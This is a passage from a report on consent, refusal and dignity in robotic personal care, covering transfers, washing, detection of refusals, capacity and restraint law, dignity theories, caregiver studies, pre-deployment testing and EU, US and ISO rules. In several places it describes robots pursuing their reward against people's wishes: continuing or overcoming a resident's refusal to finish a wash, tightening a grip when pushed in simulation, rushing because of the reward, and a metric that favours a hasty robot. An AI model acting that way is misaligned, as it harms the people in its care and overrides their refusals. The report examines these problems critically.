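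Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, and irreversible actions always require fresh consent from a human, whatever the score.

Suppose a care home resident tells her bedside tablet at six o'clock, "Help me wash tonight, but leave my hair." The tablet sends only "evening wash, room 12" to the scheduling software, which sends a bathing robot at nine to do a standard eight-step wash that includes her hair. Haklidir measures "scope creep" as the share of planned actions that fall outside the original consent. Here one step in eight does, so the score is only 0.125, even though that step is the one thing she ruled out.

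His framework would protect her better by storing consent as a structured record of who consented, to which actions, on which parts of the body, during which hours and with which exceptions. It also forbids machines to pass the consent on without her permission. The bathing robot would then receive "Not my hair" as an exception. It would also have to ask her at the bedside, so she could repeat it.

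The argument holds up in this case, although the problem is not specific to AI. A night nurse who reads "wash, room 12" on a handover sheet doesn't know about the hair either, but she would normally say something to the resident before starting. The framework has more serious gaps. Its record has a place for the person who consents but no separate one for the person whose body the robot will touch, so a daughter's approval through an app could look the same as her mother's. Haklidir also acknowledges that the framework does not yet model withdrawal of consent, which leaves out everything after the first touch.

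### What "stop" can safely mean

During a transfer, the safe response to "stop" depends on where the robot is and how much of the person's weight it is holding. The table lists the safe response at each stage as a robot carries a woman in its arms from bed to wheelchair. These responses are based on the mechanics of lifting, not on trials with care recipients.

| Phase | What the robot can safely do when she says "stop" |
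|---|---|
| Approach | Stand still or back away |
| Arms under the body | Stop pushing, then slide the arms out slowly so that they don't drag on her skin or roll her over |
| Lift | Steady her and lower her back onto the bed |
| Turn | Slow down without swinging her, then take her to the bed or the wheelchair, whichever is safer to reach |
| Lower | Return to the bed if it is still close and the way is clear, and otherwise finish lowering her gently and ask what is wrong |
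| Release | Support her until she is sitting securely, then let go; going back to bed is a new transfer |

The turn is the hardest phase. Suppose the whole movement takes 24 seconds and she shouts after 14. Going back would take about 14 seconds and finishing would take 10, but finishing would put her in the wheelchair she may have just refused. Returning her to the bed seems worth four more seconds in the air, unless she is in pain or slipping. She may also have shouted because a hand was digging into her ribs, in which case she might prefer a looser hold and the wheelchair. If she can answer quickly, the robot can ask "bed or chair?" while it slows down.

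A machine that malfunctions near someone usually responds by freezing. That is a bad response when a person refuses partway through a lift, because it leaves her hanging in the air. A robot that carries people therefore needs two commands, one that halts all movement in an emergency and another that means "put me down". The second requires training that the lifting robot AIREC, for example, never had. Before lifting anyone, the robot should also check that it could get her back down from every point along the route.

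If a woman refuses help with toileting before the robot has undressed her, it can leave. After that, stopping has to include covering her. If she is on the toilet and can't balance alone, the robot has to keep supporting her until a caregiver comes. If she refuses while it is wiping her, it should stop and offer her the cloth, or call somebody she prefers. Carrying her back to bed soiled and half dressed would follow her instruction literally but probably isn't what she meant.

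A wash is easier to interrupt. The robot lifts the cloth, and if it is holding up her leg, it lowers the leg first. But she is now wet, perhaps soapy, and getting cold. The robot could offer to rinse and dry her, only dry her, or cover her and leave. She could choose her usual answer before the first wash, while she is warm and dressed, and still change it on the day.

### How a refusal reaches the robot

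Speech is the clearest signal for people who can speak, but a stroke can make someone say "no" when she means "yes". The robot also has to pick up her voice over the noise of its own motors. AIREC's learned policy has no audio input.

A button or switch avoids most of these problems if she can reach it while the robot is holding her. Henry Evans used a mouse button under his thumb. Developers can make the robot stop when she presses the button, or move only while she holds it down. The second design is more cautious, because the robot also stops if she faints or falls asleep. But holding a button down is tiring, and a spasm could clamp her fingers on it or open them. If she let go in mid-air, the robot would have to put her down rather than just stop.

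Force sensors can detect someone pulling away. Muscle tension is harder to interpret because people also tense their muscles to help with a lift. The direction of the force gives a clue, since someone helping pushes with the robot's movement and someone resisting pushes against it. A towel or the robot's arm may hide the person's face, and a visible grimace can mean pain, effort or refusal. The robot can pause and ask without first determining which.

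Even trained people disagree about some of these signals. In *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014), four data collectors learned to record how nursing-home residents with dementia behaved during baths. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, their agreement was 0.85 for grabbing the caregiver but 0.27 for calling for help or protesting. Part of the disagreement arose because some observers recorded a loud protest as yelling. When the researchers combined the two categories, agreement rose to 0.50. Developers who train a refusal detector on labels like these will have trouble making it reliable and measuring how reliable it is.

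A spasm can be hard to tell from a refusal. A person's spasms may follow the same pattern each time, and a developer could record them, with her consent, to help the robot recognise them. But touch or movement can set off a spasm, so it may come just when she might also refuse. In both cases, the safest first response is for the robot to stop advancing, support her without squeezing, and ask whether to continue. Someone who can speak can then say "just a spasm, carry on", but she loses that chance if the robot decides for itself that it was a spasm.

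People who cannot speak can agree on signals in advance with their caregivers and the robot's developer. Evans already uses a wink and an upward roll of his eyes to ask for things. A signal for "put me down" has to work in every position of the transfer, so an eye movement is not enough if the camera sometimes can't see the person's face. Someone without a dependable signal should have a caregiver who knows them at their side throughout, able to stop the robot.

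### False alarms

Suppose a robot does 1,000 transfers and the person being moved refuses in 20 of them. The robot's detector catches 95 percent of refusals and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other transfers.

$$\frac{0.95\times 20}{0.95\times 20+0.05\times 980}=\frac{19}{68}\approx 28\%$$

Of the 68 alarms, 49 are false because transfers without a refusal far outnumber those with one. The detector also misses one refusal.

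These numbers are more manageable when spread over time. A home with 20 transfers a day takes 50 days to reach 1,000, so staff get one or two alarms a day. The result is much worse if the detector can give a false alarm in each of the six phases. With a 5 percent chance in each phase, and independent errors, about 26 percent of ordinary transfers set off at least one false alarm. If the robot still catches 95 percent of refusals, only about 7 percent of the transfers with an alarm involve a real refusal. Developers who report a false-alarm rate should therefore say whether it is per transfer, per phase or per second.

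A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct in a task that people refuse more often. Gozalo and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of residents with dementia become aggressive or agitated while bathing. If people refused three baths in ten, 89 percent of the alarms would be correct.

How staff respond to the alarms matters as much as the percentages. A caregiver who answers five false alarms a day will learn to press "continue" without looking. Haklidir warns that people similarly begin to approve repeated requests for consent out of habit. One remedy is for the robot to ask the care recipient first and call staff only if she says no or doesn't answer, so that a false alarm leads to a question rather than a trip down the corridor. Staff should also have to come to the bedside before they can tell the robot to continue, because they cannot see from the office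 whether she is frightened.

Loud alarms can also discourage people from refusing. The *State Operations Manual* (2025), which guides US nursing home inspectors, counts a movement alarm as a physical restraint if the resident is afraid to move because she might set it off. A woman may likewise learn to lie still if she knows that every flinch will bring two annoyed caregivers.

### Dementia and changing capacity

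In England and Wales, legal capacity concerns one decision at one time. A woman may be unable to decide whether to sell her house but able to decide whether she wants a wash, and she may manage the decision about the wash in the morning but not in the evening. A permanent "lacks capacity" setting in the robot's software could therefore be wrong by the next morning. The test is whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to use it, weigh it up and communicate a choice. For a wash, the information is fairly simple: what the robot will do, where it will touch her and what happens if she says no.

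Supported decision-making means helping a person decide instead of deciding for her. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 sources with 15 interviews to explain why people with dementia accept or refuse care. Much of what it recommends also helps people decide. Caregivers make sure the person has her glasses and hearing aid, offer a few choices that she can see, and tell her about each step so that she can agree or refuse. They stop when she asks, and if she isn't ready, they leave and come back later. During transfers, they give her something to hold on to. A robot could do most of this, but the study found that trust in the caregiver and feeling safe mattered most, and nobody knows how well a robot can earn that trust or make someone feel safe.

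Interviewees disagreed about how much choice people receiving care can have. One man who cared for his spouse said you can't always give people with dementia a choice, because it depends on how advanced the disease is. A care home worker thought staff could always give back some control, for instance by telling people what was about to happen. An open question such as "how would you like to wash?" may be too hard for someone who can still point to one of two cloths.

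When a person can't make the decision even with help, her assent and dissent still count. A robot can't reliably assess her capacity to decide in the middle of a wash, but it doesn't need to, because it should stop when she dissents whether or not she has capacity. Her capacity matters afterwards, when people work out who decides what to try next.

Sometimes a person's past and present wishes conflict. A woman might write at 70, "If I get dementia, keep me clean even if I make a fuss," then scream at 84 when the cloth touches her. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people form while they are competent should govern their later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice a person's present interests to values she no longer holds. The woman's note is a good reason to keep looking for a wash she can tolerate, with a different caregiver or at a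 different hour, but a poor reason to let a robot hold her down. She wrote it without knowing what the washes would feel like, and she may never have imagined a machine giving them.

### What helps people accept a wash

Nurses have studied refusals for decades as "resistance to care". *Strategies and interventions to reduce or manage refusals in personal care* (Backhouse, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies, 28 of them in long-term care facilities. Refusals included saying no, moving away, stiffening and hitting. Music and gentler ways of bathing had the best evidence, but many of the studies were small or weak, and no intervention eliminated refusals.

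The best-known trial, by Sloane and colleagues in 2004, included 69 residents with dementia in 15 facilities. Some caregivers learned to adapt showers to each resident, and others learned to give towel baths, in which the resident stays in bed under warm, damp towels. Aggression fell by 53 percent with the adapted showers, 60 percent with the towel baths and 7 percent under usual care.

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, rates this evidence as low to moderate quality in *Dementia* (2017). Compared with usual care, the towel bath led to about one fewer aggressive act per 15 minutes and less discomfort. The share of bath time with any agitation or aggression also fell, but that could have been chance, since each group had only 24 people.

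Gozalo and colleagues then tested the training under more ordinary conditions, with 240 residents in six homes in New York State. A few staff members took a course and taught their colleagues. Aggressive and agitated behaviour fell by 18.6 percent, a much smaller effect than in the original trial. Baths also became about a minute and a half shorter on average, even though staff gave more of them in bed, which takes longer than a shower. Baths in bed went from 14.5 minutes to 10.3, and showers from 7.2 to 6.7. A developer might conclude that a robot should bring warm towels to the bed instead of carrying an unwilling person to the shower.

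Refusal of care is also linked to how caregivers talk. In a trial with 27 residents, staff learned to avoid "elderspeak", which is talking to older people in the sugary, simplified way people talk to small children. Each percentage-point drop in elderspeak was associated with a drop of 0.43 percentage points in refusal. Giving a care robot a cute voice and having it call people "sweetie" may therefore make them more likely to refuse its help.

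Fewer refusals don't always mean more consent. Addressing someone's pain before a wash removes a reason to refuse, while other methods mainly overcome the refusal. In one study, a resident refused less often while staff were using a video of a loved one asking them to do what staff wanted. A robot could play such a video every evening, and a developer who rewarded it for completed washes might never notice that it was overcoming refusals rather than removing the reasons for them. A mouth care trial with 100 participants used a more useful measure, which was how often people agreed, in words or gestures, before the care began. The training did not reduce the number of refusals, but people agreed more often.

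Caregivers also know when to stop and try again later. For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 caregivers of people with advanced dementia. One care assistant described a man in wet clothes who would have fought anyone who tried to change him. The staff were upset but left him, and later he let them change him. Most caregivers looked for ways like this to get round a refusal, but a few relatives carried on. One daughter cut her mother's nails as quickly as she could while her mother said she didn't want it and that it hurt.

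### When carrying on becomes restraint

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a caregiver restrains a person who lacks capacity if he uses or threatens force to do something she resists. Restricting her freedom of movement also counts, whether or not she resists. The Act protects him from liability only if he reasonably believes the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if it is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Briefly holding her arm to clean an infected wound might pass this test, but continuing a routine wash while she pushes the cloth away rarely would.

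A robot cannot hold a reasonable belief that force is necessary, so a caregiver has to hold it. Someone who approved "evening wash" at six o'clock has not judged whether force is necessary at nine. It is hard to see how a home could defend a robot that continued against a person's resistance with no caregiver in the room, although the Act was not written with robots in mind and courts might read it differently.

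The American rules are more explicit. The *State Operations Manual* lists holding down a resident who resists or refuses care as physical restraint. Homes may use restraint only to treat a medical symptom, never for discipline or staff convenience. The manual's examples of restraint for convenience or discipline include holding a confused resident's arms and legs to finish her care, though staff may hold her briefly in an emergency to give immediate medical care that a practitioner has ordered. Neither the resident nor her family can authorise restraint that treats no medical symptom, so an American home couldn't use the 70-year-old's note to justify holding her down for an ordinary wash.

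The manual's definition also covers machines. A device is a physical restraint if it is attached to or next to the resident's body, she cannot easily remove it, and it restricts movements she could otherwise make. A robot's arms could meet all three conditions when the resident tries to pull away. Staff do not have to intend the restraint, so if a robot tightens its grip when she pushes, as AIREC learned to do in simulation, the home may be restraining her.

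## What counts as a failure of dignity in robotic care?

A robot that respects every refusal and restrains nobody can still leave a woman sitting on the toilet with the door open. Most people would say this harms her dignity, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, notes that campaigners on both sides of the euthanasia debate appeal to dignity. She also cites the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who argued that in medicine dignity means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. A developer who wants to avoid failures of dignity has to know which events count as failures.

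### Three accounts of dignity

Immanuel Kant argued in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that a person is an end in herself, whereas a thing has value because it serves somebody's purposes and can be replaced by something else of equal value. He wrote that whatever "admits of no equivalent, has a dignity". Nobody can lose this kind of dignity, even through a brutal wash. The failure is to treat someone as if she didn't have it, for example by having a robot move her to free a bed without considering whether she wants to move.

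Kant forbids treating people merely as means. A robot that collects data for its maker while washing someone may therefore be acceptable if the wash serves that person and they have agreed to the recording. A reward function is harder to defend if enough points for finishing the wash can outweigh the person's refusal, because it trades away something that Kant thought had no equivalent.

Kant tied dignity to reason, which makes his account hard to apply to people with advanced dementia. *The Varieties of Dignity* (Nordenfelt, 2004) describes a universal dignity that all human beings have equally for as long as they exist, and other kinds that can come and go. Of these, the most relevant to intimate care is dignity of identity, which concerns the integrity of a person's body and mind and often depends on how she sees herself. Illness and other people can both damage it. Care fails to respect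 this dignity when it humiliates her or lowers her self-respect. Because this dignity doesn't always depend on self-image, a woman with dementia whose gown hangs open in the corridor may lose dignity even if she doesn't notice.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what a person is able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum of each. These capabilities include moving freely from place to place and having "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation". On this account, a robot fails a person when it takes away an option she should have.

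In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, two women may get identical full lifts, one because she asked for it to save her energy for the afternoon and the other because her robot offers nothing else. Only the second woman has lost anything, because she had no choice.

Sharkey prefers the capability approach for judging robots. One advantage is that it does not rely on how satisfied people are. People with few options often learn to want little, so high comfort ratings shouldn't be treated as proof of dignity. But Sharkey also notes that Nussbaum's list omits privacy and that the approach gives little weight to how humiliation feels. A robot could leave all of a woman's options open and still humiliate her, so developers need Nordenfelt's account as well.

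### Failures that somebody can see

People who disagree about what dignity is can still agree that something went wrong when a person was being bathed or helped to use the toilet. The examples below are invented. The last column gives a situation in which the same behaviour might be fine.

| Failure | Example | When it might be fine |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing her needlessly | The robot pulls her nightdress up to her chest to wash her feet | She is hot and wants it off |
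| Handling her as an object | It rolls her aside in mid-conversation to reach a stain on the sheet | She is about to fall out of bed |
| Rushing her | It starts to lift her off the toilet before she has finished | She has asked it to hurry because she feels faint |
| Leaving her wet or waiting | It drives off to the next room while her back is still wet | She wants ten more minutes in the bath |
| Moving her without warning | It slides its arms under her while she is looking the other way | She has asked it not to announce routine turns at night |
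| Doing for her what she can do herself | It washes her face, although she can hold the cloth | She is tired and would rather not |
| Watching her | Its camera stays on while she uses the toilet | She has seizures and has agreed to it |

In most rows, whether something counts as a failure depends on what she wants. An observer watching a video of the wash would therefore also need to know what she had asked for to identify the failures.

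Handling someone as an object is the hardest failure to define, because any lift has to treat a body partly as a weight. Sharkey gives the example of a robot that moves a person without permission. She also worries that being carried like a baby could make people look undignified and change how others treat them. The humanoid AIREC uses this kind of cradle carry, which its developers chose for comfort. RIBA, the Japanese lifting robot, even had a teddy bear's face. A care recipient might find the carry secure and not mind how it looks, or mind only if her neighbours can see, in which case closing the door would help more than retraining the robot.

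### Dignity in human care

Human caregivers fail in all of these ways too, so a robot that sometimes leaves people waiting could still be an improvement. According to Sharkey, England's care regulator reported in 2012–13 that people received safe, suitable care with dignity and respect in around 90 percent of cases and poor care in around 10 percent. These figures don't show how many individual washes go wrong, and staff may be more careful when an inspector is present.

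Sharkey also collects some of the worst British cases from those years. A hidden camera showed care home staff washing Maria Worroll, who had Alzheimer's disease, without speaking to her. They pulled her about and slapped her. An 88-year-old woman who was deaf and partially sighted arrived at a care home from hospital with injuries, soaked in urine and wearing someone else's clothes, held together with paper clips. A man with dementia had 106 different carers in the year before he died. Such cases reach the newspapers because they are shocking, so they are a poor guide to how often care is bad.

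Some failures of dignity result more from budgets than from cruelty. Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had had a stroke, wanted a caregiver at night to help her to the toilet. Her council offered incontinence pads instead, although she was not incontinent, and in 2011 she lost her appeal.

Staffing is still a problem. The Care Quality Commission's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* describes a dementia care home where three-quarters of falls happened during the night shift, yet managers had not reviewed staffing levels. A home that can't prevent falls at night will probably also keep people waiting for the toilet. Cridge writes in *Inside CQC* that the vacancy rate in adult social care is three times that of the wider job market.

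People's experience of care also depends heavily on where they live and who they are, according to the Care Quality Commission's *Flux and fracture* (2026). Comparing a robot with current care in the home that wants to buy it would therefore be more informative than comparing it with a national average. A robot that exposes residents less than staff do in a badly run home could still expose them more than staff do in a good one.

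Sharkey considers the argument that robots don't get tired or stressed and can't lose their temper and slap somebody. This is an advantage, but it addresses only part of what went wrong in these cases. A robot can still handle someone roughly, wash her in silence or leave her in wet clothes.

### What caregivers in three countries thought

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, the 2026 study of caregivers, reports health workers' views on robots and dignity. The researchers recruited 152 people in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile through an online panel. Each participant watched short videos of four kinds of robot in random order: one that delivers supplies, one that helps patients into bed (ROBEAR), one that measures vital signs, and an exoskeleton, a wearable powered frame that helps with walking.

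After each video, participants rated the robot on several scales from 1 to 7 and could answer open questions. The ethics scale included items on whether the robot's behaviour was fair, morally right and acceptable to the participant's family.

| Robot | Ethics, US | Ethics, Mexico and Chile | Overall, US | Overall, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 | 5.84 | 6.21 |
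| Helps patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 | 5.46 | 6.10 |
| Measures vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 | 5.73 | 6.09 |
| Helps with walking | 6.16 | 6.45 | 6.07 | 6.59 |

Participants liked all four robots. On ethics, they rated the bed robot about a third of a point below the exoskeleton. The researchers suggest that people prefer machines that support a patient's own movement to machines that do the task independently. That explanation is plausible, but the type of robot accounted for only about 1.6 percent of the variation in the ethics scores. Participants in Mexico and Chile gave higher ratings than those in the United States but were less likely to expect to use the robots, perhaps because of the cost.

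In the open answers, participants linked the bed robot and the exoskeleton with dignity more often than the other two robots, because patients would feel less exposed and dependent in front of other people. They also strongly associated the bed robot with new physical dangers. One feared it "hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning". Another thought patients might lose dignity if a machine moved them instead of a person. Many in both groups doubted robots suited psychiatric patients or children, who might not understand what the machine was. The same concern applies to many people with dementia.

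The ratings may be too favourable. Before watching the videos, participants read descriptions that presented the robots' benefits as facts, for example that bed robots help prevent injuries and make patient handling safer. The study also accepted anyone with professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, so some participants may never have lifted or washed a patient. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* shows that health workers think a machine could plausibly protect a patient's dignity. But the researchers didn't ask care recipients, so the study can't show whether they would feel less exposed.

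### Lost company or relief from exposure

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots would mostly make care worse. They write that many frail older people have regular human contact only with the people who lift, shower and dress them or clean their rooms. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, so a home that buys robots has a strong reason to employ fewer people, whatever the engineers intended. Its residents would then lose the company of the staff who used to help them.

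Sparrow and Sparrow accept robots that help staff lift and turn people, provided the home doesn't cut staff or hours. They doubt that many homes would keep to this condition. The drop in night rounds at Japanese facilities with bed sensors lends this doubt some support, because it shows that residents can see less of their caregivers even when hardly anyone loses a job.

Many disabled people care more about depending less on caregivers, as Henry Evans does, or about being in charge of them, as the independent-living movement demands. They may not experience a caregiver they can't send away as company. Being bathed also means being seen naked by the person they depend on. Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reports a reader poll in which almost half of the respondents preferred a bathing robot that worked without human supervision, mainly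 because they would be uncomfortable bathing in front of a caregiver. Another 39 percent were willing to give the robot only partial control. Readers of a robotics website are not typical care recipients, but in the American online experiment, people who needed care were about as comfortable with a robot as with a human.

Sparrow, in *Robots in aged care*, accepts that there is a case for robots where people have chosen them, but warns that too much emphasis on this possibility could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a home that expects its residents to choose the robot may hire fewer caregivers, leaving the next resident to choose between the robot and an hour's wait.

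McDonald's case shows how much a person's view of a care robot can depend on the alternatives. A robot that took her to the toilet at night would probably have seemed wonderful compared with incontinence pads, but it might not have compared with the caregiver she had asked for. Sparrow and Sparrow want researchers to ask older people about robots alongside realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits, and never to present the choice as a robot or nothing. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group spends time with experts, including critics of robots, before voting. They expected such a poll to reject most of the proposed uses.

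Their condition about staffing is good, and homes could check it by recording how much time residents spend with caregivers before and after a robot arrives. But they go too far in calling any reduction in human contact indefensible, even though they have lonely older people in mind. A resident might want a robot to help her use the toilet and a person to help her bathe. If she sees less of her caregivers because she wanted privacy on the toilet, nobody has wronged her, though the home would wrong her if it then stopped sending anyone to help with the bath.

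### Gentle and still humiliating

Besides staffing, Sparrow and Sparrow are concerned about social recognition. When a woman asks a caregiver to draw the curtain and the caregiver does so, another person has treated her wish as important. A robot can draw the same curtain, but they argue that this is unlikely to give her the social recognition she needs to feel in control of her life.

This is a particular problem for a robot that has learned by copying. Suppose it reproduces a clinician's strokes and light pressure perfectly when washing a woman. Its training score would be just as high if it ignored her greeting, left her uncovered or turned her over while she was speaking. She could feel treated like an object even if the wash were the gentlest she had ever had.

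One could reply that a robot, like a shower, cannot humiliate anyone because it has no contempt for them. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (2022) defines social dignity as a person's perceived dignity, which changes through interactions with other persons. Under that definition, a robot on its own might not affect social dignity. Sharkey also thinks that how respected someone feels might depend only on people's behaviour.

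This reply may explain why some people would rather have a robot wash them, but it doesn't excuse the people who build and deploy the robot. A manager who sends it in while the door is open has wronged the resident, and so has a developer who never considered that the resident would need a towel. Sparrow admits that human caregivers often fail to show respect, but points out that people widely recognise this as a moral failing. A robot that washes someone in silence, however, may be working as its makers intended. Only care recipients can say whether that feels better or worse than silence from a person.

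### Where the failures come from

If a robot handles someone as an object or moves her without warning, the cause is probably missing training data. In OpenRoboCare, therapists demonstrated care on a manikin, so they didn't need to ask permission before rolling it over. They described their actions aloud for the researchers, and a developer could turn these descriptions into announcements for the care recipient. But the robot would not learn from them to wait for her answer, because the manikin never gave one.

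When a robot exposes her needlessly or takes over what she can do herself, the cause is more likely to be its training objective. The simulator Assistive Gym has no penalty for nakedness, and cameras can track bare skin more easily than skin under a towel. A robot rewarded only for clean skin may therefore learn to leave her uncovered. If the task counts as complete only when the robot has washed her face, the robot gains nothing by handing her the cloth. Developers could reward it for keeping her covered and for every part of the wash that she does herself.

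A robot may rush a resident because of its training or because of the home's schedule. AIREC's early rush to the wheelchair came from its reward. Another robot might move at a sensible speed until a manager gives it six minutes per resident. To tell the two causes apart, the home could run the robot when it has no other bookings. If it still hurries, the developer has to change the training.

People wait for care mostly because of scheduling, and training can't enable one robot to help ten people at once. A robot may leave someone wet because it is scheduled to help someone else, or because its developer defined the task as finished after the last wipe rather than when the person is dry and covered.

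A robot may watch the person it is caring for to guide its own movements, to let staff check on them, or to collect recordings for its maker, which can leak. Not all of these purposes require the camera to run throughout. Yueban's toileting robot, for example, keeps its camera off while somebody is on the seat. A bathing robot may have to see the skin it is washing, but it doesn't have to store the images or show them to anyone.

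## How could consent, dignity and safety be tested before deployment?

Developers test care robots in roughly this order: simulation, manikins, able-bodied volunteers, a few disabled participants, and supervised use. Most research robots that wash or lift people have not progressed beyond tests on able-bodied volunteers. A robot could pass all five stages without anyone checking what it does when the person it is holding refuses.

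| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Gross errors, such as throwing the person, across thousands of attempts and many body shapes | Pain, fear and any reaction that nobody programmed |
| Manikin | Dropped loads, excessive force, missed skin and hardware faults | How a living body tenses, helps or resists |
| Able-bodied volunteers | Discomfort, surprise and whether a stop command works | Risks to fragile bodies, and how people answer when they depend on the care |
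| A few disabled participants | Practical problems that others overlook, such as soapy water left under an arm | Rare failures, and problems for people with other disabilities |
| Supervised use | Ordinary days with tired residents, busy staff and cluttered rooms | What would happen without the supervisor |

Able-bodied volunteers rarely refuse anything, because they have agreed to an hour in a laboratory and know it will end. Unless researchers ask them to refuse, nobody finds out how the robot responds to a refusal.

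Supervised use can make a robot look safer than it is. If a caregiver steadies a woman's shoulder whenever the robot tilts her, the log may show a hundred successful transfers. Developers should count each intervention as a failure of the robot, even if the woman never noticed a problem.

### What a manikin test rewards

The bed-bathing track of the Physical Robotic Caregiving Challenge shows what developers can measure without a person in the bed. *PhyRC*, by Ye, Silver and colleagues, proposed the competition for a robotics conference in May 2025, and 56 teams from 17 countries had signed up for the simulated preliminary round. In the physical round, a manikin lies in a hospital bed with its arms and legs in slightly random positions. The robot has to wipe the visible parts of the body and the undersides of the forearms with a sponge that contains green ink and a force sensor.

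A team gets 5 points for bringing the sponge into contact with the manikin without exceeding a force limit. The main wash is worth 35 points, with up to 10 for the area covered and up to 25 for the share of contact time spent within the force limit. The forearms are scored on the same two measures, although the proposal gives their total as 20 points. The judges then divide the score by the time taken.

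Giving force more weight than coverage is sensible, but dividing by time undoes much of the benefit. The table compares two hypothetical robots on the first contact and the main wash.

| | Careful robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 5 points | 5 points |
| Area covered | 90% = 9 points | 70% = 7 points |
| Time within the force limit | 100% = 25 points | 80% = 20 points |
| Total | 39 points | 32 points |
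| Time taken | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Points per minute | 3.25 | **4.00** |

The hasty robot wins, although it misses almost a third of the body and presses too hard for a fifth of the time. The score doesn't depend on whether the robot covers, warns or dries the manikin. A team member holds the emergency stop, so the competition doesn't test whether a person in the bed could stop the robot herself.

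Ye and colleagues chose a manikin to avoid risks to people and to simplify ethics review and privacy, which is reasonable for a competition. But a high score doesn't show that the robot is ready to wash a person.

### What law and standards require

None of the main European, American or international rules appears to include a test of whether a robot respects a refusal or protects dignity. Some come close, and several cover safety in detail.

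The European rules that apply to a care robot depend partly on what the manufacturer says it is for. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch found that healthcare robots often fall between medical-device law and the international standard for personal care robots. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products meant to compensate for a disability, so it may well apply to a transfer robot. It requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence of safety and performance. It also requires informed consent from people who take part in clinical studies, but they are consenting to the study, and a robot could do well in it without any participant ever refusing the robot's help.

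The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets requirements for how machines interact with people. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, a page by a federation of ergonomics societies. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions. They must also tell operators what they are going to do and why, and manufacturers must minimise operators' discomfort and psychological stress. In machinery law, however, an operator is someone who runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine. A person receiving care counts as an operator only if she controls the robot herself. A robot might therefore comply even if it announced its next movement only to the caregiver operating it, and not to the person it was about to move.

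The regulation's safety rules would help her more. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and must, where necessary, trigger or allow protective movements, which could include lowering her instead of freezing. The machine must not drop anything it is holding. Learning must not change its settings in a way that could be hazardous. An outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary.

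The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, but care robots won't have to meet them for some time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies these requirements from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, the European Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI with a safety function in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

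Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", so that software intended only for user assistance or convenience doesn't count as having a safety function. Software that controls a lift would probably still qualify as a safety component because its failure could injure somebody, but software that decides when to cover a woman with a towel might not.

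The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards that manufacturers often use to show they comply with the law. Its standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014. By June 2026 the replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. It excludes medical applications. A draft circulated in 2024 has headings on mental stress, physical contact, autonomous decisions and data privacy, but none on consent or dignity. According to the German summary of its scope in ISO's *Robotics* (2024), that draft has no requirements for transporting people, so it may not cover transfers.

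Hoists have their own standard, ISO 10535, *Assistive products — Hoists for the transfer of disabled persons* (2021). It covers strength, stability, durability, speed and operating forces, and takes account of both the person in the hoist and the attendant. The 2021 edition added hoists with robotic features, meaning those that combine sensing, computing and some autonomy. Its list of changes also includes a new requirement for an emergency lowering device on mobile hoists. That device could help a person who wants to be put down, if somebody uses it when she asks.

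In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates patient lifts as medical devices but doesn't review most of them before sale. The FDA's *Product Classification* puts mains-powered lifts in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and exempts them from premarket notification, the usual review for such devices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-AC-powered patient lift* puts battery-powered lifts in the lowest class, with the same exemption. The Code's *Powered patient transfer device* also exempts a powered stretcher that slides a moving band under the patient. These exemptions generally don't cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology, so a humanoid robot that carries people in its arms would probably need a review. Its manufacturer would have no ready-made consent test to use.

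### A certificate for one task

Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, propose certifying a robot for one task at a time. A robot that can safely deliver meals would still need a separate certificate for transfers. They are affiliated with Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems and could profit if regulators or care homes adopted the idea. The paper is a draft, and they have not used it to evaluate any robot.

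Their example is a transfer between bed and wheelchair. It has six critical requirements.

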